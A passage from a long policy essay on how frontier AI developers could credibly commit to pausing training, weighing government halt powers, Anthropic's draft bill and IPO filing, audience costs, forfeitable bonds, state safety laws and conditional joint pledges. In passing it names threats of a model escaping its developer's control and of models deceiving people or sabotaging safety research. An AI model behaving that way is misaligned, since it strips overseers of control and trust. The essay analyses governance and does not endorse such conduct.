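A prospectus is useful evidence about a company's intentions because a false statement in one can lead to lawsuits. In its prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic said it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. This was apparently the delay that Dario Amodei announced five weeks later as an example of pacing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a developer's sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or could check when training began.

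Anthropic told investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company's further warning that its corporate structure could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". These warnings probably make a halt somewhat easier, because a shareholder who bought the stock after reading them would find it harder to complain that the board had put safety first.

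But an earlier draft of the filing called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models "inherent to remaining at the frontier", according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the final version that Anthropic does not intend to pace development on its own, apart from letting in outside evaluators. He adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research.

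Anthropic's accounts help show how much a long halt would cost. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. After a nine-month halt, the company would have no models that new to sell unless it had finished ones waiting. It has also committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, which it owes whether or not it is training anything.

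Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that its cloud contracts total around $450 billion over seven to ten years, or roughly $45 billion to $64 billion a year on average. The company could pay those bills for at least two years with no revenue. A halt of several months would hurt its competitive position but probably wouldn't bankrupt it, so its board could not fairly claim that it had no choice but to continue development.

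### Letting the government decide

A board or a trust can stop only its own company, but a government can stop Alder and Birch at the same time, which removes most of what Alder would lose by stopping. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed that the US government should be able to block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he said the decision should follow a set administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

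Under the plan, a frontier developer would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, which the White House accord on superintelligence also supports. An agency would set capability thresholds, and a developer whose model crossed one without matching safeguards would have to stop. Diario TI, a technology news site, notes that the essay gives no values for the thresholds. OpenAI's proposal from the same day relies on standards that companies agree on among themselves and gives the government no specific role.

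Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction. If only Alder adopted a 90-day wait, Birch could use the time to catch up. If the law imposed it on both, Birch would also have to wait when its own model was ready, so the gap between them might hardly change.

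Another advantage of the wait is that nobody has to prove a model dangerous. Alder and a regulator could argue for months about a test, but they can easily check whether 90 days have passed. Like Anthropic's own 14-day wait, though, it leaves room to argue about which models and which research it covers. It also isn't a halt, because Alder could train its next model during the 90 days with help from older ones. The agency's power to extend the wait may therefore matter more than the wait's initial length. If the agency could keep a model out of AI research until it was satisfied, it could stop the most dangerous part of the work indefinitely.

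### The bill that leaked

In October, six weeks before that essay, the news site Politico obtained a draft law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft set a much higher bar for stopping a model. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would inspect each frontier developer and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators themselves, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. To stop the model, the department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

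The judge could act only on a foreseeable and imminent danger that a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or severely injure more than 50 people. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, noted in November that no incident disclosed by then had reached that level. The July break-in at Hugging Face would not have met the threshold.

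The draft would probably not have stopped Alder either. A model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon could certainly lead to more than 50 deaths, but the danger is hardly imminent while the model is only on Alder's own computers. The reported powers also cover release and use, not the training of a successor.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He wrote that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He pointed out that the draft lets a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and said Anthropic was still working on how to turn pacing into law. Mowshowitz welcomed the provision on internal use, but he wants the government to stop the model first and argue in court afterwards, because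 some mistakes with frontier AI are irreversible.

A comparison with central banks suggests a further weakness in the draft, which is that an independent judge would make the final decision but would rely on people who are not independent to set it in motion. A federal judge has a job for life and no stake in any AI company. But the judge could do nothing until the Commerce Department asked, and the president can fire the secretary who runs the department at any time. The department would also rely on evaluators paid by the companies they inspect.

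Several other bills would give the government some power to stop AI development.

| Proposal | What it would stop | When | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | Training, internal use and release | Unacceptable risk, or a threshold crossed without matching safeguards | An outline; the waiting period has no bill text or sponsor |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Release and internal use | A judge finds an imminent danger of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Privately circulated to some congressional offices |
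| FRONTIER Act | Deployment | The model is dangerous | Introduced in the House in the summer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced development for a time | At once, with the temporary pause ending when federal rules are in place | Introduced in September |

None of these had become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act, and The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that senior senators from both parties have drafted their own bill. Obernolte and Trahan had published a 269-page discussion draft in June that included independent audits every six months. Its main rules for frontier developers would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion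 Draft* (2026). An expiry date makes a bad rule easier to correct, but it also lets companies wait for the rule to lapse.

A court might act before Congress does. Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order barring the company from further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist, and from building self-improving models until it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

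### Capture, from both directions

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the body meant to regulate it, usually to keep competitors out. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) replied that Anthropic's leaders were not faking their worries.

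That is probably true, but a rule can favour large companies even if the people who proposed it were sincere. Testing, resident evaluators and a three-month wait cost about the same for a company worth over a trillion dollars as for one that has only just reached the frontier. Anthropic's own framework from June would exempt any developer that earns less than $500 million a year from AI and spends less than $1 billion a year on AI research. The exemption protects start-ups but does little for a challenger that has just outgrown it.

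Capture can also mean that an industry gets weaker rules than the public wants, and the leaked draft is better evidence on this point than anything in the essays. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI at first called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. By 30 November he was much more critical, writing that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it did none of the sensible things in Amodei's essay. He suggested that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic backs it.

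Amodei has said that he will make such laws one of his top priorities. The draft would have overridden some state rules, but he now says that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed. Lobbying openly for a law that could stop its own training would be decent evidence that Anthropic means what it says, because the company would not control the law once it passed.

### A regulator with too much power, or too little

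According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The worry is reasonable in Anthropic's case, because the Trump administration barred the company from Pentagon contracts in February and in June issued the export order that took two of its models offline. An official with the power to block training could use it against one company out of a grudge and leave its rivals alone. Fist, Khan and colleagues warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* of a different misuse, in which a new regulator concentrates power in a small set of companies.

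But the government already has the power to stop models, as the June order showed, and it used that power without proper procedure. Mowshowitz argues that a formal mechanism with a quick challenge in court would be an improvement. One compromise would let an agency order an immediate two-week halt in writing, but require a judge's approval for anything longer. Developers have already shown that they can bear a halt of that length, and an official acting out of spite would soon have to explain the order to a court.

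Other critics think that the regulator would do too little. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and tests but doubts that they would constrain companies, because it is hard to specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its real policy. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block training, since the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own risks. He would prefer to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because nobody yet knows how to measure a model's danger reliably.

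His colleagues Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield warn that case-by-case approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as quoted by Common Dreams. The Davis-Besse case is a good reason to take this warning seriously, because the regulator had full legal power and still waited for proof before using it. A cap on computing power would avoid that problem, but it would restrict developers whose models were safe.

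Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants to go further than any of them. The bill he introduced with Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence outright. A ban is simpler to understand than a threshold and leaves officials less room to give way, but someone would still have to decide which models count as superintelligent.

### A government with a rival of its own

Delegation works when the new decision-maker gains less than the company from continuing development. The US government meets this condition in the race between Alder and Birch, because it has no reason to care which of them is ahead. But it does care whether American companies stay ahead of Chinese ones. When Amodei first called for pacing in September, President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A president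 who thinks this way has much the same reason to keep racing China as Alder has to keep racing Birch. China's leadership also dismissed the proposal, calling it a "Cold War playbook".

The problem depends on how long the halt lasts. Estimates of the American lead over China average about seven months, so the American government could make its own companies wait 60 to 90 days and probably still be ahead afterwards. Amodei argues that limiting chip exports would lengthen the lead and make such a wait safer. A year's halt would be longer than the estimated lead, and Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. Over that length of time, an American regulator would come under the same pressure as Alder's board did in June, and it would come from a president who can dismiss the regulator's leaders.

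## Attaching penalties through reputation, money and law

Alder can make it more expensive to carry on, even if whoever decides in June will be under pressure to do so. On the figures used earlier, the penalty for carrying on needs to be about $2.5 billion when a halt begins and $7.5 billion three months later. A damaged reputation might cost Alder that much, but nobody can set the amount. Alder could choose the size of a forfeitable deposit, though no leading developer appears to have posted one. Three American states have passed laws to fine developers that break their own published safety policies, but the fines alone are far too small to stop a developer.

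### Leaders who back down

Political scientists use the term *audience cost* for the penalty a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then not carrying it out. Fearon argued in 1994 that this penalty is large enough in democracies to make their leaders' threats believable.

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) tested whether voters punish leaders for empty threats. Americans in a survey read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version the president stayed out from the start, and in another the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. About a third of the first group disapproved of the president, compared with about half of the second, a difference of 16 percentage points. The invader succeeded in both versions, so the difference came from the empty threat. The penalty was larger if the president had escalated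 further before backing down.

This shows that the cost exists, but not that it is large enough to change a decision. Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, points out that Tomz did not compare this cost with the political cost of going to war, a comparison that a leader tempted to back down would want. Alder's calculation has the same problem, because the $2 billion for lost trust is a guess and no survey can convert disapproval into a dollar amount.

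Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders mostly avoided threats that would commit them, and left the time, place and nature of their response vague. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Voters also cared about national honour whether or not anyone had made a threat, and authoritarian opponents did not understand audience costs the way the theory assumes.

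The two findings are compatible. A leader who would be punished severely for bluffing has good reason not to bluff, so the largest audience costs may never appear in the historical record. But the record is discouraging for Alder, because Alder could easily adapt the leaders' excuses. Snyder and Borghard describe leaders who claim that an opponent's action was not the kind their threat covered, or that some minor gesture had already carried out the threat. Alder could say that its promise covered only finished models, or that a two-week pause had fulfilled it.

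A promise to halt is a promise not to act, whereas the classic research is about threats to act. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that if voters dislike inconsistency in itself, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Most of Alder's customers probably don't care about consistency in itself. They want a better model, and Alder would be breaking its promise in order to give them one.

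Alder's staff are a more promising audience. In his November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that many recruits had joined the company because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the approach but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think it will help them get the job. Amodei is praising his own company, but his account is plausible because good researchers are scarce and can easily change jobs. However, they also tend to own shares, and at OpenAI in 2023 the staff used their leverage to bring Sam Altman back.

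### Costly signals from AI companies

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner extended this line of research to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), the CSET paper that applied Fearon's distinction to AI companies. A *costly signal* is a statement or action that would be expensive for someone who did not mean it. Besides tied hands and sunk costs, the paper describes two other kinds:

- *Instalment costs* fall due over time, as when a developer agrees to keep accounting for how it uses the chips in its data centres.
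- *Reducible costs* come at the start, but the developer can recover some of them later. Research into how a model reaches its answers is expensive, for instance, but may also make the model more useful.

Instalment costs suit a halt best because outsiders can see each month's payment and notice when the payments stop. If Alder paid for resident inspectors throughout the year, dismissing them in May would warn outsiders that it might resume development in June. A reducible cost is weaker evidence because a developer that did not intend to halt might make the same investment for commercial reasons.

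The paper also compares how OpenAI and Anthropic behaved. OpenAI published a detailed account of GPT-4's dangers in March 2023, which impressed specialists, but it was overshadowed by the rush among competitors that ChatGPT's success had set off a few months earlier. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until a rival had released something similar, and so gave up an early start in the market. Few people outside the industry noticed this sacrifice at the time.

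Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman reportedly complained to her that the paper was unfair to the company. Chief executives evidently care about such comparisons, but it is unclear whether that concern is worth $2.5 billion to them.

### What Anthropic paid for dropping its pledge

The best available test of reputation as a penalty is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to withdraw its pledge to pause. Williams and Freund report that some people trusted its commitments less afterwards, and think that its ability to regain their trust will depend on whether it keeps to the new policy. They also think the old pledge had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards riskier for Anthropic's reputation, since doing so would have drawn heavy public scrutiny and perhaps regulation.

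Anthropic suffered no visible commercial penalty. It sold shares to the public nine months later and was soon worth more than a trillion dollars. This evidence doesn't show that AI companies can break commitments without penalty.

Nobody knows how Anthropic would have done if it had kept the pledge. Its revenue depends mostly on how good its models are, and a loss of a few billion dollars would be too small to detect in a company of that size. The people who relied on the pledge were mostly researchers deciding where to work and officials deciding how strictly to regulate, rather than customers. Their loss of trust might show only years later, in a resignation or a harsher law. Anthropic may also have chosen a moment when it expected breaking the pledge to do it little harm. Historians have the same difficulty when they study threats, because leaders try to avoid the cases in which they would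 suffer most.

Anthropic also withdrew its promise openly, before the promise required a long halt. Alder would be breaking its promise after a failed test, which should look much worse. The Anthropic case is decent evidence that a developer can drop a pledge early without an obvious commercial loss, but weak evidence about how much breaking one would hurt the developer. A developer that concludes from the case that it can safely withdraw early will do so in May.

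### Hostages

Alder could avoid depending on other people's indignation by putting up something valuable in advance. *Credible Commitments*, by the economist Oliver Williamson (1983), calls this a *hostage*, after the relatives medieval rulers handed over to guarantee treaties. In its main example, a supplier has to build specialised equipment to serve one customer and fears that the customer will cancel once the equipment exists. The customer therefore deposits something that it will lose by cancelling.

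Whoever holds a hostage may prefer to keep it. For example, a supplier who values a customer's deposit more than the customer's business may provoke a cancellation or falsely claim one. Williamson's solution was to choose a hostage that the giver values highly and the holder values little. He suggested that a king who loves two daughters equally should send the one the other king is less likely to want to keep.

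The obvious hostage for Alder is a bond, meaning money or shares it forfeits if it trains when its rule requires a halt. The terms below are invented.

| Question | Possible term | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much? | $7.5 billion, all of it deposited in January | A company that wants to restart training will not add to its bond |
| Who holds it? | A trustee bank with no power to release it early | Alder could otherwise persuade the holder to let it off |
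| What forfeits it? | Any training that the halt rule forbids, including after a missing test | Nobody has to decide afresh whether the model is dangerous |
| Who rules on a breach? | Three arbitrators appointed in January for a fixed fee | They earn the same whichever way they decide |
| Who receives it? | The US Treasury | The sum is large for Alder and trivial for the government |
| When does Alder get it back? | When it proves that it stopped for as long as the rule required, or when the model passes | Doubt counts against Alder |

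It is easy to choose the wrong recipient for the penalty money. If Birch stood to receive the $7.5 billion, it would have an incentive to accuse Alder of cheating. If the money went to safety research, Alder's managers could tell themselves and the press that breaking the promise had done some good.

Requiring Alder to prove that it stopped also reduces the bond it needs. The $7.5 billion bond allows for a one in five chance that nobody detects a breach. If Alder loses the money whenever it can't prove that it stopped, it would lose the bond even if nobody detected the breach, so $6 billion might be enough. The larger sum would still be sensible, since a company willing to break its promise might also fake the proof.

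Holding cash in escrow is expensive even if Alder never breaks its word. If the cash earns 4 percent a year while Alder's investors expect 12 percent, a $7.5 billion bond costs $600 million a year. Alder might instead deposit new shares in itself. Since the company is worth $100 billion, the shares would need to be worth 7.5 percent of its value. If continuing development doubled that value, the forfeited shares would be worth $15 billion, which partly addresses Patell and Guest's worry that the gains from cheating may outgrow any fixed penalty. But the loss would fall on shareholders in general, and an executive who wanted to be remembered as the first to build some new kind of AI might accept it. Alder could therefore hold its executives' unvested shares on the same terms.

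American courts are also reluctant to enforce a contract term meant to punish a breach rather than compensate for it. Property that Alder has already placed in a trust, with written conditions for its return, would probably survive a challenge better than a promise to pay later. Lawyers would need to settle the bond's validity in January, because in June Alder would have a $7.5 billion incentive to argue that it was invalid.

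Coal mining offers a precedent. Since 1977, US law has required surface mining companies to guarantee, before they dig, the cost of restoring the land, and regulators can use the money if a company abandons the site. Some states let large companies back the guarantee with only their own finances. When several of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, those guarantees came into doubt. A promise by Alder to pay a penalty out of its own future funds would have the same weakness.

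In a related proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. This would reduce the gain from winning a race, so a company would have somewhat less reason to break a halt. But the clause would apply only to profits larger than any company has yet earned, so it would hardly affect an executive worried about losing this year's customers to Birch.

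### A trial with smokers

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a randomised trial of personal bonds in the Philippines. A bank offered some smokers a savings account that paid no interest. They deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back, and if they failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave it to charity.

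Only 11 percent of those offered an account opened one. The people who received the offer, including those who turned it down, were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test after six months than people who had not received it. The difference remained in a surprise test at 12 months, when nobody still had money at stake.

The trial is good evidence that a deposit can help some people keep a hard promise, but it provides very little evidence about companies. The smokers wanted to quit and used the deposit to protect themselves against their own cravings, whereas Alder would be acting against what its managers consider its interests. No rival gained when a smoker quit. A urine test for nicotine is also far more reliable than any test of whether a model is dangerous. The low take-up may apply better to companies, since nearly nine in ten people declined even though the bond was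 small and the promise was good for them. Alder's board would be at least as reluctant to risk $7.5 billion, so a law or a joint agreement may have to require bonds instead of relying on companies to volunteer them.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each made a developer's published safety policy legally binding. All three laws apply in full to companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each law requires a developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework.

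| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework duty from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
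| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* list ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover, including danger thresholds, safeguards, security and the risks of using models inside the company. A rule for halting training is not among them, so a developer can comply without promising to stop. If it does write such a promise into its framework, breaking the promise becomes illegal.

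The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether the developer is following its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Breaking the framework has no similar exemption, so Alder's managers could not defend training after a failed test by saying they had meant well. Developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Alder might therefore have to tell officials about a failed model it was using in its own research, though the public would not see the summary.

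All of this is useful, but the fines are too small to make Alder stop. Its chips cost $200,000 an hour, so California's maximum fine for one violation equals the cost of five hours of computing. The penalty needed is 2,500 times as large. If prosecutors could persuade a court that each day of a 90-day run was a separate violation, the maximum would rise to $90 million in California and $268 million each in New York and Illinois. That total of $626 million is only about a quarter of what is needed, and the laws contain no provision for counting each day separately.

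The fines were originally meant to be larger. Amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Anthropic supported the bill, according to another copy of the committee's analysis, while two technology trade groups opposed it. New York originally set its fines at $10 million and $30 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). A revision that the governor signed in March 2026 cut them to $1 million and $3 million (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Even $30 million would not have changed Alder's decision. The European Union's AI Act comes closer, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models. If Alder's turnover were $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

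A small fine could even encourage violations. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied Israeli day-care centres that began charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy, and they did not improve when the centres dropped the fine. Alder's board might likewise treat $1 million as the price of continuing development. However, a court judgment against an AI company for breaking a safety law would carry a stigma that day-care fines do not. The laws probably deter companies mainly by giving customers, investors and staff an official finding to react to, which makes a loss of reputation more likely.

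American state laws on AI can't make a developer stop. Perez finds that they impose duties to report, assess and disclose, but give no one the power to interrupt a system. Congress could also override these laws.

Lawsuits by victims are another legal threat, and Amodei argued in November that new regulation should not weaken them. He wants companies to be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed AI laws. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it is not enough alone, because the incentives are misaligned. Alder is worth $100 billion and could not pay for a $2 trillion disaster. A lawsuit also requires a victim, and Alder could break its promise in June without hurting anyone until the following year.

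### The first alleged breach

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for hacking ability. OpenAI's framework required safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place.

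OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on substitute measures. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, not in the safety report that came with it.

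California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the office had already announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. But if the attorney general decides not to sue, nobody else can sue for the fine.

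OpenAI may have been right about what its framework meant, but the case still shows how a developer can defend itself under these laws. The developer writes the rule, interprets it and runs the tests that determine whether it applies. Schelling's casuistry, arguing that a promise doesn't cover the case at hand, is as useful against an attorney general as against a rival, and it is more useful the vaguer the original promise was.

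### Punishing only those who promise

A law that punishes broken promises without requiring developers to make any gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose Alder thinks in January that its model has a one in five chance of failing the test. If it promises nothing, it can carry on after a failure and gain $4 billion, which is the $5 billion from keeping its place less its own $1 billion share of the risk. If it promises to halt and then breaks that promise, it also loses trust worth $2 billion. The promise therefore costs Alder a fifth of $2 billion on average, or $400 million.

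Now suppose the law adds a fine large enough to make Alder keep the promise. Alder then has to give up the whole $4 billion after a failure, which raises the average cost of promising to $800 million. If the promise is worth $600 million to Alder in goodwill, Alder will make it only if the law doesn't enforce it.

People should value an enforceable promise more highly, which would offset some of this, but only if regulators, recruits and customers read the framework closely enough to tell a firm promise from a loose one. The history of Anthropic's escape clause suggests that few do. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires companies only to adopt a plan of their choice, change it as needed, and not violate it or lie about it.

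Anthropic keeps one framework for California's law and another as its real policy, a practice Mowshowitz complains about. The reason may be innocent, since the laws require particular subjects in a particular form. An attorney general could also argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy fits SB 53's broad definition of a framework, and lying about the policy would be illegal in any case. But if only the compliance document binds the company, any promise in the other document depends on reputation. Anthropic has also begun to state that some of its safety goals are not hard commitments. It lists these goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced with version 3.0 of the policy, and accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on the company.

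The simplest remedy is a law requiring every framework to state which test results would stop training, how soon, and who could lift the halt. A developer that did not intend to stop for anything would have to say so plainly, which would hurt its reputation. This is weaker than requiring a halt, but developers would no longer benefit from leaving the subject out. New York may be able to move toward such a requirement without new legislation, because the office that runs the RAISE Act can consider additional reporting and publication requirements. It probably couldn't use that power to dictate what developers commit to.

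Lawmakers could also require developers to give six months' notice before loosening a rule, as suggested earlier for Alder's own policy. Under all three laws, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. This seems to let Alder loosen its rule on the day its model fails, keep training, and tell the public a month later. A court might disagree, but the law should be explicit about whether this is allowed.

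Audits would make it harder to hide a breach. Illinois is the first state to require them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses whether the developer has substantially complied, and describes any material departure and the developer's reasons for it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

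Alder would still choose and pay its auditor, who would want the work again the following year. Audits are also slow. If Alder broke its halt rule in June 2028, the public might not read about it until 2029, when the model would be finished and Alder would have gained most of the benefit of cheating. A developer that had promised a halt would need an auditor required to report within days if training restarted early.

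## Making the promise depend on rivals

Alder needs a penalty worth billions to keep its promise, mostly because of what it would lose by halting while Birch carries on. If Birch halted too, most of that loss would disappear. A *conditional commitment* is a promise to halt that takes effect only if named rivals halt too. A developer gives up less by making one than by promising to halt alone, because it never has to stop while those rivals catch up. No leading developer appears to have signed one. Several have made similar-sounding statements, and in September 2026 some of their customers sued four of them over those statements.

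### What a joint halt costs

In the earlier example, Alder loses $5 billion by halting alone, before counting the benefit of a lower risk of disaster. Suppose that Alder has four serious rivals, including Birch, and that all five companies are alike. Of the $5 billion, $1 billion comes from the delay itself and $4 billion from falling behind, at $1 billion for each rival that continues. Each company that halts also reduces the risk of disaster by an amount worth $1 billion to each of the five, the same figure used earlier for Alder's own model.

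If Alder halts alone, it ends up $4 billion worse off than if everyone had carried on. If all five halt, Alder loses $1 billion through the delay and gains $5 billion in safety, so it is $4 billion better off. It breaks even when three companies halt and gains $2 billion when four do.

Alder would do better still if the other four halted and it didn't. It would gain $4 billion in safety and another $4 billion by pulling ahead of them. A joint halt therefore costs Alder much less than a lone one but is just as tempting to break, since Alder gains $4 billion by carrying on in either case. The $2 billion of trust it would lose offsets only half of that gain. The advantage of a joint halt is that if the rivals discover that Alder has restarted, they will restart too, and Alder will lose the benefit of their halt.

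### A pledge that needs four signatures

Now suppose each of the five companies can sign a pledge to halt if at least four of them sign. Crowdfunding sites use a similar rule, under which backers pay nothing unless a project reaches its target.

| Other companies that sign | Alder's result if it signs | Alder's result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None, one or two | Nobody halts: $0 | Nobody halts: $0 |
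| Three | Four halt: +$2 billion | Nobody halts: $0 |
| Four | Five halt: +$4 billion | Four halt: +$8 billion |

Because of the threshold, Alder cannot end up worse off by signing than if everyone had carried on. If two signatures were enough, Alder might have to halt with a single partner and lose $2 billion.

But if Alder is sure that the other four will sign, it gains more by staying out. If each of the others signs independently with the same probability, Alder does better by signing only when that probability is below two thirds. If all five companies sign with a probability of two thirds, the pledge gets its four signatures only 46 percent of the time. All five could want a joint halt and still not get one, because each hopes to be the company that stays out.

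Requiring all five signatures removes this temptation, since any refusal would cancel the halt. But it also gives every company a veto, including one that doesn't believe AI is dangerous. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and some of them never have.

### Missing rivals, disputed terms and late cheating

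Real rivals differ in how far they trail the leader. If Birch doesn't sign, Alder loses its lead in any halt longer than three months, however many other companies sign. The pledge should therefore name the companies whose signatures it requires. More distant rivals matter only in a long halt. Chinese developers trail American ones by about seven months on average, so the Americans could probably halt for three months without them but not for a year. A pledge also cannot include companies that nobody has heard of when it is written.

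The signatories may disagree about what the promise requires them to stop. Birch, for example, might stop pretraining but continue reinforcement learning and call that a halt. A conditional promise also gives Alder another excuse not to stop, because it can dispute Birch's conduct as well as its own test result. Someone outside the companies should decide whether the condition is met and set a single hour for everyone to stop. Otherwise each company will wait for the others to go first.

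A signatory might also keep training in secret. Suppose all five companies have signed a nine-month halt, and gains build up evenly over that time. A company that cheats gains at twice the rate of one that complies, until the others find out and restart. Cheating is therefore more profitable only if it stays hidden for more than half of the remaining time. If inspectors take a month to notice, a company that cheats from the first day gains about $0.9 billion instead of the $4 billion it would have made by complying.

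In the last two months, however, a company gains by cheating, because the halt is nearly over anyway. Companies can foresee this, so one that expects its rivals to cheat in the eighth month has reason to restart in the seventh, and the same reasoning may undo the halt in earlier months too. It would help to end the halt when the models pass a test instead of on a fixed date, and to leave each company's bond with the trustee for some months afterwards.

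### Appendix A of Anthropic's policy

Appendix A of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the closest thing to a conditional commitment in a leading developer's published rules. Anthropic added it in version 3.0, which also dropped the pledge to pause. The appendix covers three scenarios.

| Scenario | Evidence needed | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead with a "highly capable" model | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
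| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until it reduces risk at least as well as they do |
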